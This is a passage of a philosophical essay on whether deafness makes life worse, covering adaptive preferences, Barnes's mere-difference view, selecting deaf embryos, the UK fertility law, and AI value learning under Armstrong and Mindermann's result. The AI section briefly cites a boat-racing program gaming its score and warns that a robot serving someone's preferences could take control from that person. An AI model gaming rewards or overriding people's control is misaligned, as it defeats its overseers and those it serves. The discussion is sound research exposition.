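Philosophers who doubt these reports often appeal to adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster took the idea from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox learns nothing about the grapes, but his wish changes without his noticing because wanting what he cannot have is unpleasant. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning by experience that one prefers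 something else. He suggested a test, which was roughly whether the preference would switch back if the option became available.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum was more concerned with injustice. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described poor women in India who had put up with lower pay than men, or with violence at home, because they had never been led to expect anything better. She held that the treatment was wrong even though they accepted it. But she did not think all adaptation was suspect, since children who wish they could fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off for it. She distinguished the two kinds of case using a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, which includes using the senses.

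Applied to deafness, the argument is that a woman born deaf could not have heard well no matter how much she wanted to, so she had good reason to stop wanting to. She also has no memory of music or a friend's voice to compare with her present life. Her satisfaction may be sincere and still be weak evidence about the value of hearing.

This is a serious argument, but Deaf people's answers suggest that they have not adapted to everything. They complain about being left out of conversation at family dinners, about doctors who provide no interpreter and about schools that kept them from signing. In New Zealand, they rated their living conditions much lower than hearing people rated theirs. If deaf people tended to dismiss whatever they could not have, they would also have lost interest in family conversation. They are more content with being deaf than with being left out.

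Elster's test gives mixed results. The National Association of the Deaf softened its opposition to children's implants as the devices improved, which suggests the opposition may have been partly sour grapes. But its position hardened when gene therapy offered some children much better hearing. The test is meant for individuals, though, and few of the Association's members could have had the treatment themselves.

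### Barnes's reply

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has made the best-known defence of disabled people's testimony. In *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability*, Barnes (2014) calls her position the mere-difference view. On this view, a disability does not by itself make a person worse off, although it may do so in a society that treats disabled people badly. Some effects of a disability may still be bad. A deaf man may miss birdsong, and a gay man may regret that he cannot have a biological child with his partner, but neither regret shows that the man's life as a whole is worse than it would otherwise have been.

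Barnes replies to the argument from adaptive preferences in *The Minority Body* (2016), and the reply goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone's preferences adapt to what is possible, so adaptation alone is no reason to discount them.
2. A preference is suspect only if the person has adapted to something bad.
3. Whether deafness is bad is the question under dispute, and deaf people's reports are some of the main evidence on it.
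4. Anyone who discounts the reports because deafness is bad has therefore assumed the answer.

Barnes adds that people could use the same method to dismiss what members of any minority say about their own lives. If a gay woman in a hostile society says she is glad to be gay, someone could explain this away as her way of coping.

The reply works against anyone who discounts the reports only because they are surprising, but it does not show that the reports are right. A critic can also argue that deafness is bad on independent grounds, such as the alarms and shouted warnings that a deaf person misses, without assuming anything about the reports. But the critic then has to weigh these losses against what Deaf people say they gain, and the charge that they have adapted to deafness adds little to the argument.

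The dispute is partly about what the deficit view means. *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* argues that the best version of the view is that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one. This could be true even if many deaf people had excellent lives. The surveys of adults support this claim for society as it is, but not the stronger claim Barnes attacks, that a disability by itself makes a life worse.

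Savulescu and Kahane, who think deafness makes a life worse, define a disability as a stable trait that significantly lowers a person's well-being in her circumstances, not counting the effects of prejudice. A trait can therefore be a disability in one place and not in another. On Martha's Vineyard, where hearing people signed, deafness would have lowered well-being much less than it does in a modern city.

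Most people do not sign, and this is because they rarely meet a deaf person, not because they dislike deaf people. Savulescu and Kahane can count the resulting isolation as a disadvantage of deafness, since prejudice did not cause it. Barnes can count it as society's failure to accommodate deaf people. A hearing parent deciding about an implant needs to know how large the isolation is likely to be, which does not depend on how it is classified.

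### If deafness is neutral, is it wrong to cause it?

Kahane and Savulescu raised a different objection in 2016. If being deaf were no worse than being hearing, deafening someone would seem harmless, yet almost everyone thinks it would be terribly wrong. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports that they call their position the "detrimental difference view".

Barnes (2009) had anticipated this objection and denied that her view allows people to cause disability or withhold medical treatment for it. She gives two main reasons why deafening an adult would be wrong even if deafness were neutral. Deafening someone interferes with their body without justification, and it forces them through the difficult process of relearning how to live. Both reasons would also apply to secretly changing a stranger's sex, although being male is no worse than being female.

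Babies are a harder case for Barnes, because a newborn has nothing to relearn and no plans to interrupt. She answers that people generally disapprove of altering traits that shape a child's identity, such as sexual orientation. But if this reason rules out deafening a hearing baby, it also counts against giving hearing to a deaf one, a conclusion she wanted to avoid.

Andrić and Wündisch (2015) argue in *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* that Barnes's defence fails. *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong* agrees with Barnes that causing disability is wrong, but argues that her two reasons, that it interferes with another person and that it imposes transition costs, do not explain why in a number of cases. Suppose a newborn has an infection that will destroy her hearing by tomorrow, and a safe drug would stop it. Nearly everyone thinks the doctor should give the drug. A ban on interference cannot explain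 this, because a doctor who did nothing would not be interfering. Nor can transition costs, because the baby would have almost none.

A defender of the mere-difference view can still explain the duty by appealing to the baby's family. Speaking Finnish is not a misfortune, but it would be wrong to let an English couple's daughter grow up understanding only Finnish if a pill could prevent it, because she could not talk with her parents. Most babies have hearing parents, so this reasoning applies to most cases without implying that deafness is bad in itself.

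The company that hearing brings is a weaker reason to give the drug if the baby's parents are Deaf and sign fluently. Someone who thinks the doctor should give it just as readily in that family believes hearing is valuable apart from that company, while someone who hesitates has moved some way towards Barnes's view. Whether parents may select for a deaf child is a separate question, because selection does not take hearing away from anyone.

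Intuitions about such cases are not neutral evidence either, because they come mostly from hearing people, who tend to overestimate how bad disability is. In her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes says that they misunderstood her view and overlooked how unusual the problem of evidence is in discussions of disability.

### People who have lived both ways

The objection that deaf people have not experienced the alternative applies equally to hearing people. A hearing man has never been a fluent signer among other signers, and wearing earplugs for a day would teach him only what it is like to be cut off from other people. If lack of experience disqualifies a Deaf woman from saying that hearing would not improve her life, it also disqualifies him from saying that it would.

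John Stuart Mill proposed a test for disputes of this kind in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that the way to find out which of two pleasures is better is to ask people who know both. Several groups have some experience of both hearing and deafness, but each has only limited experience of one of them.

People who become deaf as adults, after decades of hearing, usually describe it as a loss. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, an Australian study, cites earlier findings that becoming disabled can lower well-being, in some people for the long term. Being deaf from an early age seems easier. *How do face masks impact communication amongst deaf/HoH people?*, which surveyed people in Britain and Spain, found that deaf people who lost their hearing early in life reported a better quality of life than those who lost it later. Signers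 in the same survey reported lower well-being than non-signers. This fits poorly with the cultural view, though differences in schooling or work may explain it.

Late-deafened people are a good source on how hard it is to become deaf. They know less about the life that Deaf people defend, because most of them never learn to sign or join a Deaf community. I. King Jordan, the former Gallaudet president, is one of the exceptions, but his case isn't enough to generalize from.

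Adults born deaf who receive an implant go from deafness to some hearing, but they gain so little that giving up the implant does not show they would reject full hearing. Children who receive implants early may understand speech well, but few remember life before the implant. Hearing children of Deaf parents know both a signed and a spoken language and have lived among both deaf and hearing people, so they can judge whether a signing home lacks anything that a speaking one has, though they do not know what it is like to be deaf on a street or at a hearing school.

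Gene therapy may provide better evidence, since the trial by Jiang and colleagues included adults. Someone who grew up signing and then gained good hearing could compare the two lives more directly than anyone before. But these people would have wanted to hear enough to have surgery, and they would have missed the sensitive period for hearing.

People who had been both deaf and hearing would also judge their new life by values they had formed in the old one, as the Deaf and hearing mothers in Sparrow's argument do. A woman who misses the ease of signing with her friends and a man who is delighted by music might both be reporting accurately, and Mill's test would not settle the question unless nearly everyone who had lived both ways agreed.

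## May parents want a deaf child?

Deaf people who are content with their own lives have little reason to fear deafness in their children, and some would welcome it. Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, a Deaf couple in the United States, set out to have a deaf child and asked a sperm bank for a deaf donor. Spriggs (2002) reports in *Lesbian couple create a child who is deaf like them* that the bank replied that deafness from birth is "precisely the sort of condition" that disqualifies a donor. The women turned to a deaf friend with five generations of deafness in his family. With his sperm they had a deaf daughter, Jehanne, and about five years later a deaf son, Gauvin.

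The story became public in 2002, after Gauvin's birth. According to *Disability*, a 2011 article on defining the term, the women argued that deafness was an identity, not a medical affliction. They said a hearing child would be a blessing and a deaf child would be a special blessing.

Ken Connor, president of the Family Research Council, a conservative American campaign group, called the choice "incredibly selfish" and objected to the children having lesbian parents. Nancy Rarus of the National Association of the Deaf was also critical, saying that deaf people "don't have as many choices".

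### How common is the preference?

The best-known figure comes from a 1997 conference on the "Deaf Nation" at the University of Central Lancashire. Middleton, Hewison and Mueller (1998), in *Attitudes of Deaf Adults toward Genetic Testing for Hereditary Deafness*, report that 13 of the 87 deaf British delegates who filled in a questionnaire left on their seats, or 15 per cent, said they would prefer deaf children. People who attend a conference on Deaf culture are likely to have stronger views than other deaf people, and Middleton (1999), in *Reply to Michie and Marteau*, accepted that the sample was biased. An American survey of 74 deaf and hard-of-hearing college students found a similar share, 19 per cent.

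Most of the delegates who preferred deaf children did not want to use genetics to have one. Of these 13 delegates, nine showed no interest in a test in pregnancy and four would consider one. In all, 14 of the 87 delegates would consider a test. More than half thought that genetic testing would do more harm than good, compared with 21 per cent of the American public in an earlier survey.

Wanting a test is also different from being willing to act on the result. Middleton, Hewison and Mueller (2001) surveyed 1,314 people across the UK about this in *Prenatal Diagnosis for Inherited Deafness*. All the hearing respondents had a deaf parent or child.

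| Group | People surveyed | Interested in a test | Would consider ending a pregnancy if the fetus was deaf | Would consider it if the fetus was hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf | 644 | 132 | 8 | 3 |
| Hard of hearing or deafened | 143 | 56 | 6 | 0 |
| Hearing | 527 | 258 | 41 | 0 |

According to the paper's abstract, two per cent of deaf participants would prefer deaf children and consider ending a hearing pregnancy. This figure represents three of the 132 deaf participants who wanted a test, or fewer than one in 200 of all the deaf people surveyed. More deaf people would have considered ending a deaf pregnancy. Most of those who wanted a test, deaf or hearing, wanted it to prepare for the child, for instance by planning which language to use at home.

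Of the 132 deaf people interested in testing, 73 did not mind whether a child could hear, 48 preferred a hearing child and 11 preferred a deaf one. Nine of the 11 were culturally Deaf. Middleton and colleagues suggest that the other two may have worried about teaching a hearing child to speak, or already had a deaf child and wanted a sibling to share the experience. The survey has its own bias, since only 14 per cent of the people who received the questionnaire in a magazine returned it.

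Hearing children of deaf adults feel much the same. In an anonymous online survey of 66 of them, 72 per cent had no preference between deaf and hearing children. Sixty per cent thought that reproductive technology to select for or against deafness should not be available.

Middleton and colleagues point out that people may find it easier to choose between embryos than to end a pregnancy. In preimplantation genetic diagnosis, a clinic fertilizes several eggs outside the body, tests a few cells from each embryo and transfers one that the parents want. For *Genetic testing of embryos* (2008), Baruch, Kaufman and Hudson surveyed 415 American fertility clinics, and 186 replied. About 3 per cent of those offering embryo testing, roughly four clinics, had provided it to couples who wanted to select for a disability. The figure counts clinics, not couples, and covers every disability, so it does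 not show how many deaf couples have chosen a deaf embryo. Such requests are still rare, according to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's ethics opinion *Transferring embryos with genetic anomalies detected in preimplantation testing* (2018).

Some deaf people want deaf children, but most have no strong preference, and very few would select for deafness. Ted Supalla, a deaf linguist, said in the magazine feature *deaf by design* that he saw nothing wrong with choosing deafness, and compared it to choosing a child's religion or school. His own children can hear, which is probably typical.

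### Five different acts

People who debate "choosing deafness" often group together acts that differ in how much they raise the chance of deafness and in whether the same child would have existed if the parents had acted differently.

| Act | Effect on the chance of deafness | If the parents had acted otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Hoping for a deaf child | none | the same child |
| Declining to screen | none | the same child, or another if they had acted on the result |
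| Choosing a deaf donor | raises it, sometimes to a half or more | a different child |
| Choosing a deaf embryo | makes deafness almost certain | a different child |
| Deafening a hearing child | makes deafness certain | the same child, able to hear |

Hoping for a deaf child harms nobody, though a child who learns that her parents were disappointed she could hear might suffer. Until recently, almost no parents screened for deafness. Deaf couples who do neither of the things in the middle of the table still have deaf children more often than other couples, because some share a form of inherited deafness. According to *deaf by design*, one theory is that marriages between deaf Americans in the nineteenth century may have doubled the frequency of deafness caused by faults in two connexin genes. If so, Bell's prediction was partly right, although the effect was limited to certain kinds of deafness.

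Duchesneau and McCullough chose as their donor a friend with five generations of deafness in his family. Deafness that runs through that many generations is usually dominant, meaning one copy of the gene is enough to cause it, so each of his children would have had roughly an even chance of inheriting it from him. Choosing an embryo would make a couple much more certain of having a deaf child.

Almost everyone condemns deafening a hearing child, and the earlier arguments about Barnes's mere-difference view suggest several reasons why. *Reasons and Reproduction*, a 2023 paper on gene editing, reports no known case of it. It also treats refusing a cochlear implant as similar to deafening in its outcome for the child, because in both cases the same child would otherwise have heard. The comparison fits refusing a successful gene therapy better than refusing a present-day implant.

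### Davis and the child's choices

Genetic counsellors try to help clients decide without steering them. This is hard when a deaf couple want help having a deaf child, because most counsellors think it is better to be able to hear. Describing the conflict as one between the parents' freedom and the child's welfare does not help resolve it if the parents deny that deafness harms the child.

In *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, the bioethicist Dena Davis (1997) instead describes a conflict between the parents' freedom and the freedom that the child will have as an adult. Her argument does not depend on whether deafness is a disability. In her view, parents who choose to have a deaf child limit her with a disability or, if deafness is a culture, confine her before birth to a small group of people and a narrower range of work. Either way, Davis thinks that the parents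 wrong the child and that counsellors should not help them.

Davis's argument is stronger against selecting a deaf child than the similar argument is against refusing an implant. An implant gives a deaf baby only uncertain access to speech, whereas a hearing baby with signing parents learns both speech and sign without special effort. If all that mattered were the number of options open to a child, a Deaf couple would have good reason to prefer a hearing child.

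The difficulty is that a right belongs to a particular person. Amish parents who take their son out of school early deprive him of an education he could have had. Gauvin, however, could never have been a hearing boy, because his mothers would have had a different child if they had used a hearing donor.

### The non-identity problem

The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his best-known example, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby right away and gives him a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. So unless this child's life is so bad that it is not worth living, he cannot complain that she made him worse off. This conflicts with the strong intuition that she should have waited for his sake.

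Applied to selecting for deafness, the argument runs as follows:

1. An act harms a child only if it leaves that child worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. If her parents had chosen a different donor or embryo, the deaf child would not have existed.
3. Deaf people's lives are well worth living.
4. Choosing a deaf donor or embryo therefore does not harm the deaf child.

Hardly anyone disputes the third step, even among people who think deafness is a serious misfortune. The second step holds when parents choose a donor or an embryo, but not when they deafen an existing child, so someone can accept selection and condemn deafening without contradiction. The argument also doesn't justify parents who refuse treatment for the child they have selected.

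Critics usually attack the first step. Suppose a couple conceive a child in order to sell him into slavery. He would not otherwise have existed, and his life might still be worth living, yet the couple have plainly wronged him. Davis could say that parents who select for deafness also create a person after deciding to deny his right to an open future. But the slave's owner is doing something to an existing person that he could stop doing, whereas nobody is keeping a deaf child from hearing if no treatment would work for her. The example shows that parents can wrong a child who owes her existence to their plan, but it is doubtful whether selecting for deafness is such a case.

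Parfit himself left the girl's choice open to criticism. He suggested that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would otherwise have lived. On this view, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

### Procreative beneficence

In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu turned this thought into a principle for parents, which he called procreative beneficence. Savulescu and Kahane (2009) argue in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* that couples who decide to have a child have a significant moral reason to select the one who can expect the most well-being, given his or her genes. Under this principle, a couple with two healthy embryos, one deaf and one hearing, would have a reason to choose the hearing one if that child was likely to have the better life.

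The principle of procreative beneficence does not favour normal children as such, and in a place like Martha's Vineyard the reason to prefer a hearing embryo might almost disappear. Where deafness lowers well-being, the principle gives parents a reason to choose a hearing child. It does not help settle whether deafness lowers well-being, a question on which Barnes and Savulescu disagree. Someone who thinks deafness is a mere difference can accept the principle and still find nothing wrong with choosing a deaf embryo. *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one's child?* (Wallis, 2019) applies Barnes's view to this choice and considers the circumstances of particular Deaf families.

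Other critics reject the principle itself. Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objects that Savulescu slides from the claim that parents have some reason to want the best for their children to the claim that they must try to produce the best child possible. Parker (2007), in *The best possible child*, agrees that future parents have important obligations about the lives their children can foreseeably expect, but denies that these include a duty to have the best child available. Another objection is that the principle seems to give parents in a racist society a reason to select for skin colour, since children of one colour can expect better lives there.

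The strength of any reason to choose a hearing child matters more than whether such a reason exists. A couple who are already having embryos tested can choose a hearing one with little extra effort or expense. A fertile couple would have to go through hormone injections and egg collection and pay a large bill, with no guarantee of a baby. Those burdens could easily outweigh even a significant reason.

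Savulescu did not want the law to enforce his principle. In *Deaf lesbians, "designer disability" and the future of medicine*, Savulescu (2002) defends the freedom of couples like Duchesneau and McCullough to select a deaf child, although he thinks they would do better to choose a hearing one. Selection harms no child, and he argues that people can find out which lives are good only if couples may act on their own judgement. He is willing to describe refusing an implant as neglect, which is consistent with this view because the refusal affects a child who already exists.

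### Levy and Fahmy

Deaf parents who want deaf children usually say that they want to share a language and a way of life with them. DRZE's *Fields of Application of PGD for Selecting Embryos with Certain Characteristics* reports that couples who selected for a disability at clinics similarly argued that a child without it could not become a full member of the parents' community.

Levy, in *Deafness, culture, and choice* (2002), answers that deaf parents don't need to do anything special to share their culture with a hearing child. A hearing baby picks up sign language from signing parents, just as an immigrant's child picks up the language spoken at home, and also learns the majority's language. The child belongs fully to two cultures, and Levy thinks her future may be as open as anyone's. Choosing deafness therefore closes off the hearing world to the child and gives her nothing she would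 not have had anyway.

He is right about the language but less convincing about full membership, because hearing children do not attend the schools through which Deaf culture has mostly passed. A hearing daughter, unlike a deaf one, probably can't have the dormitory friendships that her mother had. That is a reason to expect some distance between a hearing child and her parents' community, but it has to be weighed against everything the hearing child gains.

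Levy does not think the harm is great. He describes deafness as a real but not especially severe limitation, and he points out that parents constantly limit their children's futures without doing wrong. He traces the parents' mistake to the fact that many deaf people grew up cut off from their own families and fear that a similar barrier will divide them from a hearing child. He thinks the fear is misplaced, because their child will sign, but that others should respond to it with compassion.

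The philosopher Melissa Seymour Fahmy (2011), in *On the Supposed Moral Harm of Selecting for Deafness*, asked whether anyone could condemn selecting for deafness without condemning a good deal of ordinary reproduction. If a man and a woman both have the usual recessive form of GJB2 deafness, all the children they conceive together will be deaf. They know this when they marry, and they could have hearing children by using a donor. Anyone who says it is wrong to have a deaf child when a hearing one was possible seems committed to saying that this couple should not conceive children together.

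A critic can answer that asking people to give up having biological children demands much more of them than asking them to choose one of their own embryos over another. This reply preserves the objection to choosing a deaf embryo, but only as a modest objection that other considerations can outweigh. It is also a weaker argument against Duchesneau and McCullough than it might seem, since they needed a donor in any case and had a friend they knew and trusted.

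Jonathan Glover, a British ethicist, took a much stronger view in 1992, when this kind of screening was still hypothetical. He wrote that screening to ensure that only a disabled child would be conceived "would surely be monstrous". Camporesi quotes the passage in *Choosing Deafness with Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis* to show how soon the hypothetical case became real. Glover explains the reaction by saying that we do not believe it is just as good to be born with a disability. That belief might justify calling the choice a mistake, but calling it monstrous requires a victim, and Parfit's argument makes it hard to identify one.

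### The British ban

In an international survey cited by Middleton and colleagues, 35 per cent of American genetics professionals, but only 9 per cent of British ones, said they would perform prenatal diagnosis for a deaf couple who wanted deaf children. Britain has had a law against selecting a deaf embryo since the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008, but the United States has no such national law.

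Section 14(4) of that Act added a rule to the 1990 Act, which governs licensed fertility clinics. Under the rule, clinics must not prefer donors or embryos known to have a genetic abnormality over those not known to have one, if the abnormality carries a significant risk of a serious disability, illness or other medical condition. The Act does not mention deafness or define "serious". But the government's explanatory notes to the bill referred to reports of people abroad choosing deaf donors to have a deaf child, and said the rule would prevent this.

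Deaf campaigners objected in 2007 and 2008, under the slogan "Stop Eugenics". They thought the law was declaring deaf people less worthy of being born, and were not mainly asking for a right to create deaf children. A Deaf couple who needed fertility treatment and did not mind whether their child could hear might learn that one of their embryos was deaf, and the clinic would then have to put a hearing embryo ahead of it. Hearing couples could choose a hearing embryo, but Deaf couples could not choose a deaf one. The government agreed to remove the reference to deafness from the explanatory notes, but Parliament still passed the rule. It came into force in October 2009 and is still law, as section 13(9) of the 1990 Act.

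The rule is narrower than people on both sides sometimes suppose. It does not oblige anyone to test embryos, and a couple whose embryos are all deaf may use one. It does not apply to deaf couples who conceive naturally or to a woman who uses a friend's sperm without a clinic, so it would not have stopped Duchesneau and McCullough from doing this in London. It covers deafness only if deafness is a serious disability, which the campaigners dispute.

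The arguments for banning the choice are weaker than the arguments against making it. Selection does not harm the child, so the usual reason for restricting parents does not apply. Procreative beneficence gives couples a moral reason not to choose deafness, but Savulescu, who proposed the principle, wanted them to be free to ignore it. Davis's argument would support a ban if the non-identity problem did not undermine the child's right to an open future. A government could still argue that clinics and public money should not help people to have children who will face avoidable difficulties. That is a better reason for refusing to pay for the choice than for forbidding it, especially when so few people want to make it.

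### Tests that hearing parents use

Many Deaf people fear that hearing parents will use these tests on a far larger scale. *Deaf Community and Genetics* (Emery, Palmer and Boudreault, 2013) describes the concern that a hearing society with little knowledge of Deaf culture will encourage testing so that parents have hearing children.

Sparrow, who had argued against public funding for a perfect "bionic ear", thinks this fear is well founded. *Implants and ethnocide* retells that thought experiment with a "Babel fish", a device that lets a minority's children understand the majority's language, and then compares genetic tests with real implants. Implants have not destroyed Deaf culture so far, partly because they work imperfectly and many users still sign. A failed implant can leave a child stranded between cultures, but genetic tests would not, because hearing parents would have hearing children.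 Sparrow therefore expects parents to accept the tests more easily than implants, and the number of deaf children to fall dramatically if the decision is left to individual couples.

The 2001 survey suggests a slower decline, at least from testing in pregnancy. Only 41 of the 527 hearing people, or 8 per cent, would have considered ending a pregnancy because the fetus was deaf. All 527 had a deaf parent or child, and people who have never met a deaf person might be more willing to do so. Choosing an embryo is a smaller step than ending a pregnancy, but it requires fertility treatment, and most hearing couples who have a deaf child did not know beforehand that they carried a gene for deafness. Sparrow's prediction is much more likely to come true if health services offer every couple a test for such genes before they conceive.

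Sparrow concludes that Deaf activists should concentrate on whether health services routinely offer testing, since it is probably too late to stop the technology. He also wants governments to treat the matter as a question of justice between two groups as well as of individual liberty. But he doubts that this will be enough, because people who see deafness as a medical condition will see testing as disease prevention. He suspects that nobody can resist the drive to eliminate deafness without first challenging that view.

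His principle that the state should not take sides between cultures also applies to the British rule. A government is not neutral if it lets clinics help couples avoid having a deaf child but forbids clinics to help couples who would prefer one. It could become neutral by allowing both choices or neither. In the online survey, most hearing children of deaf adults would have allowed neither.

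## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a value from an error

Oralists and Deaf adults agreed that pupils in oral schools kept signing, but oralists said this was because signs were easier, while Deaf adults said it was because the language was valuable. People still disagree in this way about why some adults decline implants and some couples hope for deaf children. Researchers who want AI systems to learn what people value by observing them have encountered a general version of the same problem.

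### Learning values from behaviour

Programmers often tell an AI system what to aim for by writing a reward function, which scores outcomes or actions, but this is hard to get right. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a boat-racing game in which a program got a high score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. A person's wishes are much harder to write down than the aim of a boat race.

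A value learner is an AI system that tries to work out what people value from what they do, say or approve of, so that nobody has to write it all down. The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour that scores well. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the everyday example of social networks, which use people's past behaviour to choose what to show them.

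A program that only has to imitate a good driver can work well even if it is wrong about what the driver wanted. Being right about this matters much more if the system will act for someone in situations she has never faced, for example by advising a Deaf woman about a treatment that did not exist when she last made a choice.

To get from behaviour to values, the program also needs an account of how values lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a planner. The simplest planner is perfect rationality, on which people always do what scores highest for them. A more forgiving one is noisy rationality, on which people choose better options more often but sometimes slip. Its usual form is

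P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

where P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, R(a) is the reward for it, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality.

### Ten refusals

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an audiologist offers a Deaf woman a cochlear implant every year for ten years, and she declines each time. Suppose the option she values more has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and β = 2. If she values being deaf more, she declines in any given year with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 0.88. If she values hearing more, she declines only by mistake, with probability 0.12.

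Each refusal is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely from a woman who values being deaf. If she decides independently each time, ten refusals favour that explanation by e²⁰, or about 485 million to one. Even if a value learner started with odds of a million to one against her valuing being deaf, it would end with odds of about 485 to one in favour.

A third possibility is that the woman values hearing but habitually does as her friends do, and none of them has an implant. Suppose this habit adds 2 to the pull of declining when she chooses, although she gets nothing from it. The pull of declining is then 2, against 1 for accepting, and she declines with a probability of e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e²), which is again 0.88.

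| What she values | Pull of habit | Chance of declining once | Chance of declining ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being deaf | none | 0.88 | 28% |
| Hearing | none | 0.12 | about 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Hearing | 2 towards declining | 0.88 | 28% |

The refusals almost rule out a woman who values hearing and has no habit of following her friends. They cannot separate a woman who values being deaf from one who values hearing but follows her friends out of habit, because the refusals are equally likely in both cases. If the value learner's starting odds, called the prior, were nine to one in favour of habit, they will still be nine to one after ten refusals or ten thousand.

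A deaf man who accepts an implant may value hearing, or he may value being deaf and have given in to his hearing relatives.

Observing the woman in new settings would not separate the two explanations, because a critic can always replace a refuted story about bias with another. If she moved to a town where nobody knew her and still declined, the habit of copying her friends would be a poor explanation. But the critic could answer that she had carried the habit with her, or that a lifetime among Deaf people had made her afraid of change.

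### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that there are rival explanations of this kind for everything anyone does. To make the problem as easy as possible for the value learner, they assumed it already knows a person's whole policy π, which specifies what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. A planner p turns a reward function R into a policy, so a planner and a reward function together explain the person if p(R) = π.

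Their first theorem is that every reward function passes this test with some planner, because a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π does so whatever the reward function is. Any planner capable of producing π also does so for some reward function. So even if we knew everything the woman would do, that knowledge alone would not rule out any set of values.

Three of the pairs that fit are extreme:

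| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Does whatever scores highest | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants to do each thing she does |
| Does whatever scores lowest | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly perverse and always does what she values least |
| Ignores the scores | 0 for everything | She values nothing and simply behaves this way |

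Armstrong and Mindermann agree that nobody would believe the second or third account of a real person, but they point out that people reject such accounts because of what they already assume about one another, not because of anything they have observed. They call these assumptions normative and compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without adding a premise. In the implant example, ruling out the absurd accounts still leaves value and habit as explanations, and thoughtful people have believed each of these about Deaf adults.

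A machine cannot avoid this problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues on faulty reward signals. If a machine has no information about which planner is right, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The choice of explanation also determines what counts as help. If the woman declines the operation out of habit, a machine that talked her into it would be giving her what she wanted, but if she values being deaf, it would be doing what Armstrong and Mindermann call overriding her preferences. They warn that a robot trying to serve an irrational person's preferences has a reason to take control away from that person. A robot that mistakenly believed someone was irrational would have the same reason.

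### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This rule, known as Occam's razor, might be expected to favour a sensible account of the woman over a bizarre one. Armstrong and Mindermann tested the idea by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function as the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Their argument has three steps:

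1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can work out the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A program for the policy therefore needs to be at most slightly longer than a program for the simplest pair.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build the pair in the last row of the table with a few more instructions, namely "ignore the reward and do this" and "score everything 0".
3. The pair on which she values nothing is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair there is.

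The same reasoning covers the other two rows. A programmer could exclude these rivals by hand, but reversing the signs produces a more awkward one. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) fits the woman's behaviour exactly as well as (p, R) does.

We could explain a woman's behaviour by saying that she values being deaf and usually gets what she wants, or that she hates being deaf and usually acts against her own wishes. Writing down the second explanation takes only two extra minus signs, so the two are about equally simple, and we cannot choose between them by preferring simpler explanations.

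"Slightly longer" depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible pair of planner and reward function, but they would first need to know which pair was sensible. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Judging the planner or the reward function alone doesn't either. The simplest possible reward function scores everything 0. Perfect rationality is a very simple planner, but it treats every action as an expression of the person's values, even when a smoker who wishes she could quit lights a cigarette.

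Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account is more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. One of their examples is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account has to include that difference. A sensible account of the woman would similarly have to include how much of her refusal came from habit, fear of surgery, false beliefs and attachment to her life, and her behaviour is consistent with many different combinations of these. The problem of reversed signs does not depend on this conjecture.

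### Asking her

If we ask the woman why she declines, her answer is also behaviour, so it is part of her policy and the theorem applies to it too. She may say that she values being deaf because it is true, because her friends expect her to say it, or because she has talked herself out of wanting what she could not have (an adaptive preference). To learn her values from her words, the value learner needs a planner that connects values to words.

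Testimony is very good evidence of what people value if we assume that they know what they want and mostly say so. This usual assumption is reasonable, but the two sides dispute it when they argue about Deaf people's reports on their own lives, so a machine that adopted it would be taking a side. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of themselves are unstable. Even the order of the questions can change what people say they value, and people are partly blind to their own biases.

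What people say can still rule out cruder explanations. Deaf people's complaints about family dinners show that they are not content with everything, but they may have become content with deafness in particular.

Changes of mind are no easier to interpret. The blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. If the machine wanted the first button all along, the switch overrides its preference. If it wanted the second all along, the switch lets it act on its preference. It may also have been fully rational throughout, with the switch changing what it wanted.

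A young man raised on speech who joins a Deaf club at twenty, learns to sign and then declines an implant can be described in the same three ways. His parents might say that the club took him over, and his new friends might say that it freed him from his parents' expectations. He might say that he came to like different things.

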